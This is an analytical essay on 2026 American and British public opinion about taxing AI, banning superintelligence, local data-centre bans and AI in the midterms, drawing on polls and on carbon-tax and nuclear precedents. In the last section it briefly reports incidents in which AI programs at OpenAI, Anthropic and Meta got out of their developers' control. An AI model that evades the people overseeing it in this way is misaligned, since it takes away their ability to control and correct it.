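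"Work done by AI" could mean a large employer's automated call centre or a freelancer's chatbot, so respondents had to guess who would owe the tax. YouGov then had an AI system interview people about AI's effects on Britain over the next ten years. One man volunteered that "AI firms and those profiting from the replacement of human workers" should pay a levy to fund a universal basic income. He clearly meant a tax on others, not himself, though this is a single answer that YouGov selected.

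American pollsters have usually specified who would pay the tax. Working Families Power, a progressive campaign group, commissioned a poll on an automation tax in 2026. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports that 69% supported taxing large companies that replace workers with AI and using the money for an unemployment fund. According to The New Republic, the sample was 2,511 registered voters whom the group classed as working class based on their income, education, type of work, home ownership and savings. It included extra people from swing districts. The results therefore describe only working-class voters, who probably have the most to gain from such a fund.

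The tax was still the least popular idea in the poll. Free training or education for displaced workers had 84% support, and 79% wanted rules forcing companies to share their productivity gains from AI with workers, through higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours. Those rules could easily cost an employer more than a tax would. Voters may prefer them because the gains would go straight to workers, or because the word "tax" puts some people off.

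Taxes on AI companies have had similar or slightly higher support. In July 2026, Data for Progress reported that between 59% and 74% of voters supported taxing AI companies, depending on what the money would fund. The table below lists the four purposes.

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) includes a March question about who should pay for a programme to protect workers from AI-driven job loss. Of the respondents, 49% chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, 27% chose a tax on people with more than $50 million in assets, and 25% were not sure. Support for the AI company tax was almost the same among Kamala Harris voters (47%) and Donald Trump voters (50%), which is unusual for a tax. However, respondents couldn't choose to have no tax or no programme. The result is good evidence that people would rather tax AI companies than rich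 individuals, but weaker evidence that they want a new tax at all.

Sanders has proposed going much further by making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund, and Ramzanali counts public ownership among his 34 ways to tax AI. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) reports an experiment on Sanders's proposal with 1,690 adults. Support was 69% among the half who read that "a Senator" had proposed it and 64% among the half who read that the senator was Sanders. The 5-point gap is about as large as its margin of error, so naming Sanders, a well-known socialist, may not have reduced support.

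Verasight didn't offer "not sure" as an answer to the stock transfer question, and many people would probably have chosen it. When the same respondents were asked why AI companies propose regulations, 33% said they weren't sure. Most supporters of the version without Sanders's name were only "somewhat" in favour.

| Who would pay | What the money would fund | Poll (all 2026) | In favour | Against |
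|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not specified (tax on work done by AI) | Not specified | YouGov, Britain | 47% | 20% |
| Large companies that replace workers with AI | Unemployment fund | Working Families Power, in Common Dreams | 69% | – |
| AI companies | Training for displaced workers | Data for Progress | 74% | – |
| AI companies | Job creation | Data for Progress | 74% | – |
| AI companies | Expanded unemployment insurance | Data for Progress | 70% | – |
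| AI companies | Universal basic income | Data for Progress | 59% | – |
| Companies that profit most from AI | Protection from AI-driven job loss | Blue Rose Research | 49% | Not an option |
| AI companies, through half of their stock | Publicly owned fund | Verasight, no senator named | 69% | 32% |

No row in the table lists AI users as the people who would pay the tax, though businesses that use AI might well bear part of a tax on AI companies.

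Politicians also sometimes describe these taxes differently. Alex Bores, a congressional candidate, proposed a token tax in April 2026 to help fund payments to Americans if AI displaces workers. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) quotes his policy memo calling it a "modest tax on AI consumption". That phrase sounds much more like a tax on customers than "a tax on AI companies" does, yet both could describe the same law. A poll comparing the two descriptions would be a cheap way to test how much the majorities depend on who people think will pay.

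### What the money would pay for

The Data for Progress results are the best evidence that the purpose of a tax matters, because AI companies would pay in every version. A tax to fund a universal basic income had 59% support, which is still a majority but 15 points lower than support for a tax to fund training or new jobs. Voters also liked the tax for training slightly more than a 30-day government review of new AI models, which had 69% support.

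Data for Progress didn't report results for a question that left out how the tax revenue would be used, so its results can't show whether earmarking by itself makes the tax more popular. The lower British figure of 47% isn't a fair comparison, because a third of those respondents took neither side and Britain has different parties and taxes.

Blue Rose's March poll also found a preference for jobs over cash. Asked to choose how the government should protect Americans from AI-driven job losses, 54% wanted it to create good jobs, 17% wanted it to give people money directly, and 15% wanted no intervention. Harris voters also preferred jobs to cash, by 57% to 21%.

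But cash does well in other surveys. *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports a survey by Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies what the public expects of companies. About two thirds of respondents thought everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate, including 75% of Democrats, 62% of Republicans and 57% of independents. Almost every group's first choice for sharing that wealth was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. A dividend also came first in a Verasight survey described below.

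These results look contradictory because the surveys posed different problems. Blue Rose asked how to protect people from losing their jobs, and a new job is the obvious answer. Just Capital asked how to divide AI's profits, and cash is an obvious way to do that. People may also think of a dividend as something they already own and a basic income as welfare. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, concludes from a Blue Rose poll of 12,000 people that Americans think the gains from AI should be "broadly and equally shared". The poll asked about a hypothetical future in which machines do almost all paid work.

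If this explanation is right, support for the same monthly payment, funded by the same tax, could be quite different depending on whether politicians describe it as compensation for lost jobs or as a share of AI's profits. None of these surveys tested that directly.

The youngest adults in the Just Capital survey were an exception, leaning towards public ownership, share transfers, retraining and spending on AI safety, and away from cash. This fits Verasight's experiment on the stock transfer, in which 81% of adults under 30 supported the version without Sanders's name, compared with 62% of those over 65. Only half the sample saw that version, and each age group was a small part of that half, so the exact gap is uncertain.

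### Boxes people leave empty

One result seems to show that most Americans don't want to tax AI. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 adults on 3–8 June 2026. Respondents ticked all the actions they would ask policymakers to take on AI from a list of seven.

| Option | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Tax AI companies and data centres and pay the revenue to all Americans as a dividend | 39.9% |
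| Free retraining programmes for all workers | 37.3% |
| Easier access to unemployment benefits | 36.3% |
| Remove tax breaks and other incentives for data centres | 35.9% |
| Make student loan payments depend on employment and income | 24.5% |
| Ban the use of AI and strictly enforce the ban | 17.7% |
| Do nothing | 8.7% |

In a tick-all question, the 60% who didn't tick the tax don't necessarily oppose it. The percentages add up to about 200, so respondents ticked only two boxes on average, and many may have marked just their favourites.

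The effect can be large. Only 37% ticked retraining, but 84% of the voters in the Working Families Power poll supported free training for displaced workers. The samples and policies differ, and working-class voters may want training more than most people do, but it is very unlikely that more than half the country opposes free retraining. Verasight's own results on AI companies show a similar gap. Less than two weeks after 40% ticked the tax and dividend, 69% of a different sample supported taking half of the companies' stock, a much more drastic policy.

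The tax option also combined a tax on AI companies, a tax on data centres and a payment to everybody, including the rich, so someone who wanted to tax AI companies to pay for hospitals had no matching option.

A tick-list is more useful for comparing the policies on it, since people were equally free to tick any of them. The tax and dividend got the most ticks, but its lead over the next three options was within the margin of error. It got more than twice as many ticks as the ban on using AI, which is strong evidence that taxing AI companies is more popular than banning AI use. The 18% who ticked the ban is still a surprisingly large share, because the ban would outlaw chatbots that people already use, making it far more extreme than a research ban or a pause.

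### When the cost becomes visible

Verasight and Blue Rose described taxes on companies without mentioning prices. Opponents of a real tax would mention them, since companies can pass much of a tax on to their customers. Respondents to the CSAIP survey did read an objection to each policy, but a one-sentence objection is milder than what voters hear before an election.

Carbon taxes are probably the best precedent for a tax on AI use, because they are also charges on something that many businesses and households use. Voters in the US state of Washington have twice rejected one. The 2016 initiative would have returned the money through a lower sales tax, help for low-income workers and tax cuts for manufacturers, and about 59% voted against it. The 2018 initiative would have spent the money mainly on clean energy and other environmental projects, and 57% voted against it.

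A Crosscut/Elway poll of 400 voters a month before the second vote found 50% in favour, 36% against and 14% undecided. The initiative would have tied even if every undecided voter had opposed it, so its defeat means that either the poll overstated support or some supporters changed their minds. The opposing campaign, which warned of higher energy prices, had more than $30 million, most of it from oil companies. AI companies could afford a campaign many times larger against a tax they disliked.

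People may also doubt that they will get the money back. After France's yellow vest protests, which began over fuel taxes, Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed the public about a carbon tax that would return its revenue equally to every adult. Most respondents would reject it, they report in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022). People overestimated how much they would lose and wrongly thought the tax would hurt the poor most. Telling them the facts helped only a little, because opponents tended to dismiss good news about the tax.

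In Blue Rose's March survey, 79% of respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI-driven job losses. People with so little confidence in the government might support an AI dividend in a poll but later not believe that they would receive the money.

Earmarking the revenue may reduce the distrust. In *Public willingness to pay for a US carbon tax and preferences for spending the revenue* (2017), Matthew Kotchen, Zachary Turk and Anthony Leiserowitz estimated that the average American household would pay $177 a year for a carbon tax. People most wanted to spend the revenue on clean energy and infrastructure, but they also supported helping coal workers who lost their jobs, which is very close to taxing AI to help the workers it displaces. However, the 2018 initiative in Washington also promised how its revenue would be spent, and voters still rejected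 it.

An AI tax has some advantages over a carbon tax because fewer people would notice its cost. Nearly everyone buys energy, and drivers see the price of petrol every week, but 24% of the adults in Verasight's survey of 18–19 June never used AI tools, and many others use free ones. If a company passed on all of a 3% tax, a $20 monthly subscription would cost 60 cents more. Businesses would pay larger amounts, but their customers would struggle to tell how much of a price rise came from the tax.

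Washington's voters also became less hostile to a carbon price once one was in place. The legislature created a carbon market in 2021, and in 2024 about 62% voted against an initiative to repeal it. By then the revenue was paying for projects that people could lose. An AI tax might similarly be harder to remove than to introduce, especially if it paid for a dividend. But the comparison is loose, because the electorate had changed and voting against a repeal differs from voting for a new charge.

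The carbon evidence is a good reason to discount the current majorities for taxing AI, but not to expect them to vanish. A tax on AI companies to fund job training has 74% support and would still have a majority if it lost 20 points. In Britain, a tax on work done by AI has 47% support, which is already less than half. A token tax that appeared as a separate line on every chatbot bill would have most of the features that made carbon taxes hard to pass.

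### Fear of losing a job

Experiments provide only limited evidence that people become more supportive of taxing employers who automate when they learn more about the threat to jobs. If worry about unemployment explained support for the tax, this information should increase it. For *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers about the effects of automation on employment in three survey experiments. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade, or make them more supportive of policies to prepare workers for future disruption. The political speeches that Battiston and colleagues tested later didn't clearly change support for a robot tax compared with no speech.

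AI was much weaker when Zhang ran those studies, and the workers in them may have found the threat too distant to matter. The threat had become more personal by 2026, when 56% of respondents to Blue Rose's March survey were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year. But only 52% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job within a year for any reason. Any reason includes AI, so at least some people became more worried when the pollster mentioned it. The 56% is therefore an unreliable measure of how many people expect to lose a job.

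People were more worried about the economy as a whole than about their own families. Blue Rose found that 77% were concerned about AI eliminating entire industries faster than new ones could appear, and 79% about young people finding fewer jobs. Someone with a secure job, or no job, can share these concerns and support a tax because of them.

The belief that the companies responsible should pay seems to explain support for taxing AI better than personal fear does. In the same survey, 55% agreed more with the view that tech companies shouldn't make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the American jobs it eliminates, while 24% thought the companies should profit as much as the free market allows. Trump voters favored the first view by 46% to 30%. That view combines a limit on profits with a duty to pay for lost jobs, so some people may have agreed with only half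 of it.

This wouldn't necessarily make people support a tax on AI use. It is easy to support taxing a company that makes billions from AI and dismisses its staff, but a token tax would also apply to a small business that pays for a chatbot to answer emails and hasn't dismissed anyone.

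## Whether public opinion can slow AI development

Public opinion can slow AI only by changing the law or what companies find worth building. Campaigners who want a slowdown mostly agree that voters support them, but they disagree about what to ask for. Some would campaign for mandatory safety standards, which won every comparison in the AI Policy Institute's polls. Others would campaign for a pause, which lost to standards but easily beat no regulation.

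### Asking for standards or asking for a pause

Colson and the AI Policy Institute are the obvious advocates of safety standards, and their best argument is that standards could pass Congress. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, so a law on AI almost certainly needs support from both parties, and large majorities in both favor safety standards. Supporting standards also gives a politician's opponents very little to attack.

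The standards in this plan might not slow AI development. A developer that passes its safety tests can carry on as fast as before, and a weak law may only require tests that companies already run. Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, suspects that some AI companies want this. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes his summary of their message, which ends "Don't really do too much".

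The Future of Life Institute and Sanders would ask for more than safety standards. Congress has passed no such standards for advanced AI, so the realistic alternative to a pause may be no regulation, which most voters like even less. Advocates can also argue that demanding a pause moves the debate even if it fails, because safety standards might look like a modest compromise next to a ban. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

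There is some experimental evidence on this last idea, but it isn't very encouraging. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments about animal rights and climate campaigns. A radical group made a moderate one more popular through radical tactics, such as damaging property, but not through radical demands. A senator who introduces a bill is making a radical demand with an ordinary tactic, so the bill may not have this effect.

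### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 combines the two plans. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI. The pause would end once a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules for safe development. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, so the bill would eventually produce something close to the standards that voters prefer. The main difference is that development would stop while officials wrote the rules.

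The agency would also monitor advanced models for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The US would seek international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

The bill's definition of superintelligence could reduce public support for it, which Data for Progress found to be 68%. Most polls have described superintelligence as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. The bill would cover AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. It would separately cover AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Today's best models arguably match people at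 a broad range of tasks already, and the magazine Reason ran an article in November headlined *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Whether or not a court would agree, opponents could tell voters that the bill would take away their chatbots.

Congress hasn't passed the bill, which was unlikely to pass quickly. Cappelletti (2026) explains in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Republicans controlled both houses when Sanders and Casar introduced the bill six weeks before an election, and that lawmakers had failed to agree on much milder rules. The bill will expire with this Congress in early January.

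Democrats won both houses in November, so Congress would probably be more receptive to a new version of the bill. *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* (Birenbaum, 2026) reports that Casar will again lead the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has more than 100 members, and will meet weekly with the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries. But a majority in the House takes 218 votes, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take two thirds of both houses.

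Casar seems to have adjusted to this. The same Reason article reports that in November he named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), as a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban may win more public support because people seem more willing to accept a ban when they lose less by it, and this one wouldn't take away any product they use. It could still slow development a lot if AI comes to do most of the research at AI companies. The ban would be hard to define because engineers already use AI to write code, and a law would have to separate tools that help researchers from systems that replace them.

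### Trump's voluntary commitments

Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight of AI, even though some came from the heads of leading AI companies, as Cappelletti notes. He has also defended the industry's data centres against growing local opposition, according to Levy's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (2026).

On 29 September, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump and AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

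These promises resemble the safety standards that voters like, except that a company has no legal duty to keep them. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll preferred mandatory to voluntary review by about three to one, but the accord could still weaken demand for a law. People who pay little attention to AI may hear that companies have hired auditors and assume that somebody has dealt with the problem.

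An executive order issued the same day as the accord may also muddle future polls. It told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", although it didn't change the legal definition, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. If the new name catches on, some people will take a question about banning superintelligence to mean banning all AI, and support for a ban will probably fall.

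### Local bans on data centres

Opposition to AI has led to bans in one area, data centre construction. Gallup found that 71% of Americans oppose building data centres in their local area, according to Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026). A University of Massachusetts survey of 1,000 adults in August found opposition at 65% overall and 52% among Republicans, its researchers report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

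In June 2026, Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, held one of the first votes on limiting data centers. The side that wanted limits won all six local votes before November and 40 of 41 on 3 November, according to the election site Ballotpedia (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters approved five full bans and twelve partial ones, and in Wilmington, Ohio, they overturned four rezonings that would have let developers build.

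Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, used a broader definition and counted 47 measures. The restrictive side won 46 of them. In his tracker, the margin varied with what voters were deciding.

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a particular project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
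| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rule that doesn't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, which set financial conditions for developers in Perry, Ohio, passed with 87%.

Full bans did at least as well as temporary or partial ones, which is the opposite of what polls on AI development tend to find. One reason may be that the ballot measures, like support-or-oppose poll questions, didn't let any town choose between a ban and something milder. The AI Policy Institute's local ban also won by 57% to 21%, but it no longer won when the alternative was a data centre with AI guardrails. The towns also differed, so the table can't show that any given town would prefer a full ban.

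These towns weren't typical either, since many held a vote because a developer wanted to build there or because angry residents had collected signatures. All 47 measures together drew only about 260,000 votes. But the result probably isn't just due to where the votes took place, because 76% of voters in the national CBS News exit poll opposed a data centre in their community.

A local ban slows AI only if the developer can't easily build somewhere else. Campaigns for statewide bans have failed so far, and a company blocked in one Ohio village can try the next county. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt on building or upgrading AI data centres, which would stop developers from simply moving elsewhere in the country. According to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*,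 the halt would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ended it, so it would continue indefinitely if Congress did nothing.

States could also make data centres more expensive without banning them. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas, the incoming senator, James Talarico, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that may soon cost the state $3.3 billion. It also reports that the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, called for a moratorium until the legislature passes restrictions. Unlike Wilmington's halt, one in Texas could matter to AI companies, because the state is large and has many data centres.

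### Whether people are voting against AI or against power bills

Opposition to data centres depends heavily on where they would be built, which suggests that AI is not the main reason for it. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town.

Mentioning AI also makes little difference to opposition to data centres. In April 2026, the polling company Change Research described data centres to some voters as powering technologies such as AI and to others as facilities that store information and process data. The company's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* reports 55% opposition to national construction when the description mentioned AI and 51% when it didn't, with even smaller differences for local construction. Perhaps the mention had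 little effect because most people already connect data centres with AI. But the result doesn't support the idea that people object to AI itself.

AI is one of the concerns people raise about data centres, but not the most common. In an October survey by TrueDot.ai, 23% of voters named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres and 15% named harms from AI. OpenAI paid for that survey and would presumably prefer voters to worry about electricity rather than AI. University of Massachusetts researchers, who had no such interest, let people answer in their own words. In their survey, 28% mentioned environmental damage and 15% mentioned quality of life.

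Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports polling in which support for a data centre depended most on whether people expected it to make their community a better or worse place to live, so electricity prices may not be the main reason for opposition. People's judgement about their community could include noise, traffic, jobs and the look of the place, and might also include a feeling that the developer doesn't care about the people nearby.

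The votes could plausibly be about AI. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres "a convenient proxy for major debates regarding the future", such as inequality and the power of technology companies. Mills reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether the buildings would be used to watch them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control.

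The votes probably reflect some unease about AI, but they are mostly about what a large building would do to the neighbourhood. Developers could reduce the opposition by paying for their own power plants or choosing emptier land. Neither step would make AI safer, and a campaign for a pause that relied on this anger might lose much of its support if developers offered residents a better deal on electricity.

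### What the midterms showed

Data centres were an issue in many 2026 campaigns. The Democrats who won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia included hard-line policies on them in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Some Republicans also campaigned against data centres. Chuck Gray won a House primary in Wyoming after promising to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026).

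It is much harder to tell whether any of this changed votes. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But in an earlier NBC poll, only 3% had named AI data centres as the most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Buchanan said AI came last in his own post-election polling, with 1% saying it drove their vote.

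TrueDot.ai tested how much wording can explain gaps like this. It asked a random half of its 1,952 registered voters how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked only those who said yes how much. In that half, 33% said data centres influenced their vote. The 24-point gap is far larger than its margin of error, which is about 4 points before weighting. Many voters will apparently say out of politeness that an issue influenced them, unless the pollster makes it easy to say it didn't. NBC's 56% may be inflated in the same way.

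NJTODAY.NEWS' *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports an exit poll published by Climate Power, a campaign group, in which voters in contested areas favoured Democrats over Republicans on data centres by 21 points. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that opposition to data centres benefited Democrats, because most opponents voted for them. But most opponents would have voted Democratic even if data centres had changed nobody's vote. In the CBS exit poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a local data centre. If there were equal numbers of each and all voted for their own party, 58% of the opponents would vote Democratic.

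Some evidence even points the other way. Reason mentions an analysis of campaign advertising in which Democrats who featured data centres tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The magazine suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with less of an advantage. Alternatively, candidates may have used the issue most where they were already struggling. Neither explanation suggests that data centres were a decisive issue.

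All of this concerns data centres. A candidate can oppose them and have no opinion on a pause, so we can learn very little from the midterms about how voters would treat a politician who wanted to slow AI research.

### What the campaign money bought

The closest thing to a test of positions on AI safety was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the state's AI safety law. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, spent more than $8.1 million against him, and that a rival network, Public First, spent about $15 million in his favour. Super PACs are political groups that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation, and its donors include the venture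 capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters could oppose Bores without rejecting the issue. It is also hard to blame industry money for the result, because the safety side outspent its opponents by nearly two to one. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

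By late October, just 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The industry spent the most in South Carolina's Senate race, where groups linked to Leading the Future put more than $4 million behind the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

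That defeat is limited evidence, because it was a bad year for Republicans in general and most candidates backed by either network lost in Fortune's tally of the closest races, as Stan notes. The larger headline totals are also misleading. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, adds AI spending to that of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone. AI super PACs spent about $79 million across 68 seats.

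Donors may get more for their money from the safe seats. Candidates who would have won anyway still remember who helped them, and other politicians notice what happened to Bores. White makes a similar point about cryptocurrency groups, whose influence depends partly on lawmakers fearing them. Lawmakers should be a little less afraid after November, though Leading the Future still has just over $20 million.

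### Why broad agreement often fails to become law

American politicians regularly ignore large majorities, even on issues far more familiar than AI is now. In 2013, polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun sales, but a bill to extend them failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public support for 39 policies in each US state and compared it with state law. The law matched majority opinion only about half the time. A match was more likely when the issue was salient, which puts campaigners on AI at a disadvantage, because very few voters name AI when pollsters ask what matters most.

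Neither party has much reason to risk backing a pause either. Many voters trust neither party on AI, and Republicans and Democrats mostly agree that it should be regulated, so a politician can't easily use the issue to win over the other side's voters. If one party did adopt a pause, the other might turn against it. A POLITICO poll on data centres gives a little evidence for this. Views of them changed noticeably when the question linked them to Trump, according to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*.

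The economist Mancur Olson described another obstacle in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a policy would impose a large loss on a few firms and give a small benefit to each other person, the firms have more reason to organise. A pause could cost an AI company billions of dollars, so it can justify hiring lobbyists in every state. A voter who worries about AI gains only a slightly safer future by writing to Congress, and would benefit just as much if somebody else wrote instead.

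Data centres reverse this, because the harm falls on a few thousand people who live near one another and know which building they oppose, while most of the benefits go elsewhere. Residents can also put the question on a local ballot, where voters can decide it separately from issues like inflation or the war in Iran. Their success is therefore weak evidence that national opposition to AI could succeed in the same way, but it suggests that campaigners should consider statewide ballot measures on safety standards, which about half the states allow. A federal law could override the result, though, and Leading the Future is campaigning for one.

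Officials and voters can also want different things. Wilmington's council rezoned about 546 acres for data centres in February, and in November about 80% of voters chose to overturn the rezoning. Councils often hope for tax revenue from such projects, while residents mostly notice the development itself.

Local officials' views on AI itself have been closer to the public's. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed them in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Most supported government oversight, and a majority of Republican officials came to support it between the two surveys, around the time ChatGPT came out. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The surveys are old and didn't cover members of Congress, but they suggest that some officials fail to act because they don't know what to do, not because they disagree with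 voters.

### What a shock could change

Many people who want a pause expect public opinion to matter only after something goes badly wrong. Some frightening incidents have already happened. Common Dreams reports that Sanders and Casar wrote their bill in response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which acknowledged that their AI programs had got out of their control. This news doesn't seem to have alarmed the public, since the share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast was practically the same in Pew's February 2026 survey and AP-NORC's September poll. Nobody died in these incidents, and many people may never have heard of them. However, opposition to local data centres grew by 12 points in about four months without any comparable event.

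Nuclear power is the usual comparison. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Nuclear Power* (1994), Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap's review of three decades of American polls, found that support for building more reactors fell right after the accident, partly recovered, and then declined until most people were opposed. Regulators stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year, but Congress didn't ban anything. Utilities had already almost stopped ordering reactors by 1978, because costs had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Public fear probably made reactors more expensive, but it didn't start the decline in orders.

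One of the most effective American restrictions came before the accident. In June 1976, Californians voted by about two to one against a measure that would have blocked new reactors and gradually cut the output of existing ones unless the state legislature was satisfied that they were safe. Days earlier, partly to head off the measure, the legislature had passed some milder laws, including one that barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. That ban was still in force in 2025, when there was no permanent site for the waste.

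That history supports both groups of campaigners. Voters rejected the stricter measure and politicians passed a milder one, as advocates of standards would expect. But the threat of the stricter measure seems to have helped the milder one pass, and the condition in the milder measure turned it into a halt of nearly fifty years. A pause on AI "until proven safe" could last just as long, whatever its supporters intended.

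The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 quickly changed German law on nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors in late 2010. Within days of the accident, it ordered the oldest ones to shut temporarily, and that summer parliament voted to close all the reactors by 2022. The last shut in April 2023. Britain and France kept their reactors after the accident.

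Germany was different because it had a large anti-nuclear movement, a Green party that had already been in government, and an earlier nuclear phase-out plan that Merkel could largely return to. American supporters of a pause have a draft law, but no comparable party and no ally in the White House. After an AI disaster, Congress might well act within weeks, and it would probably start with whichever bill already had support in both parties.
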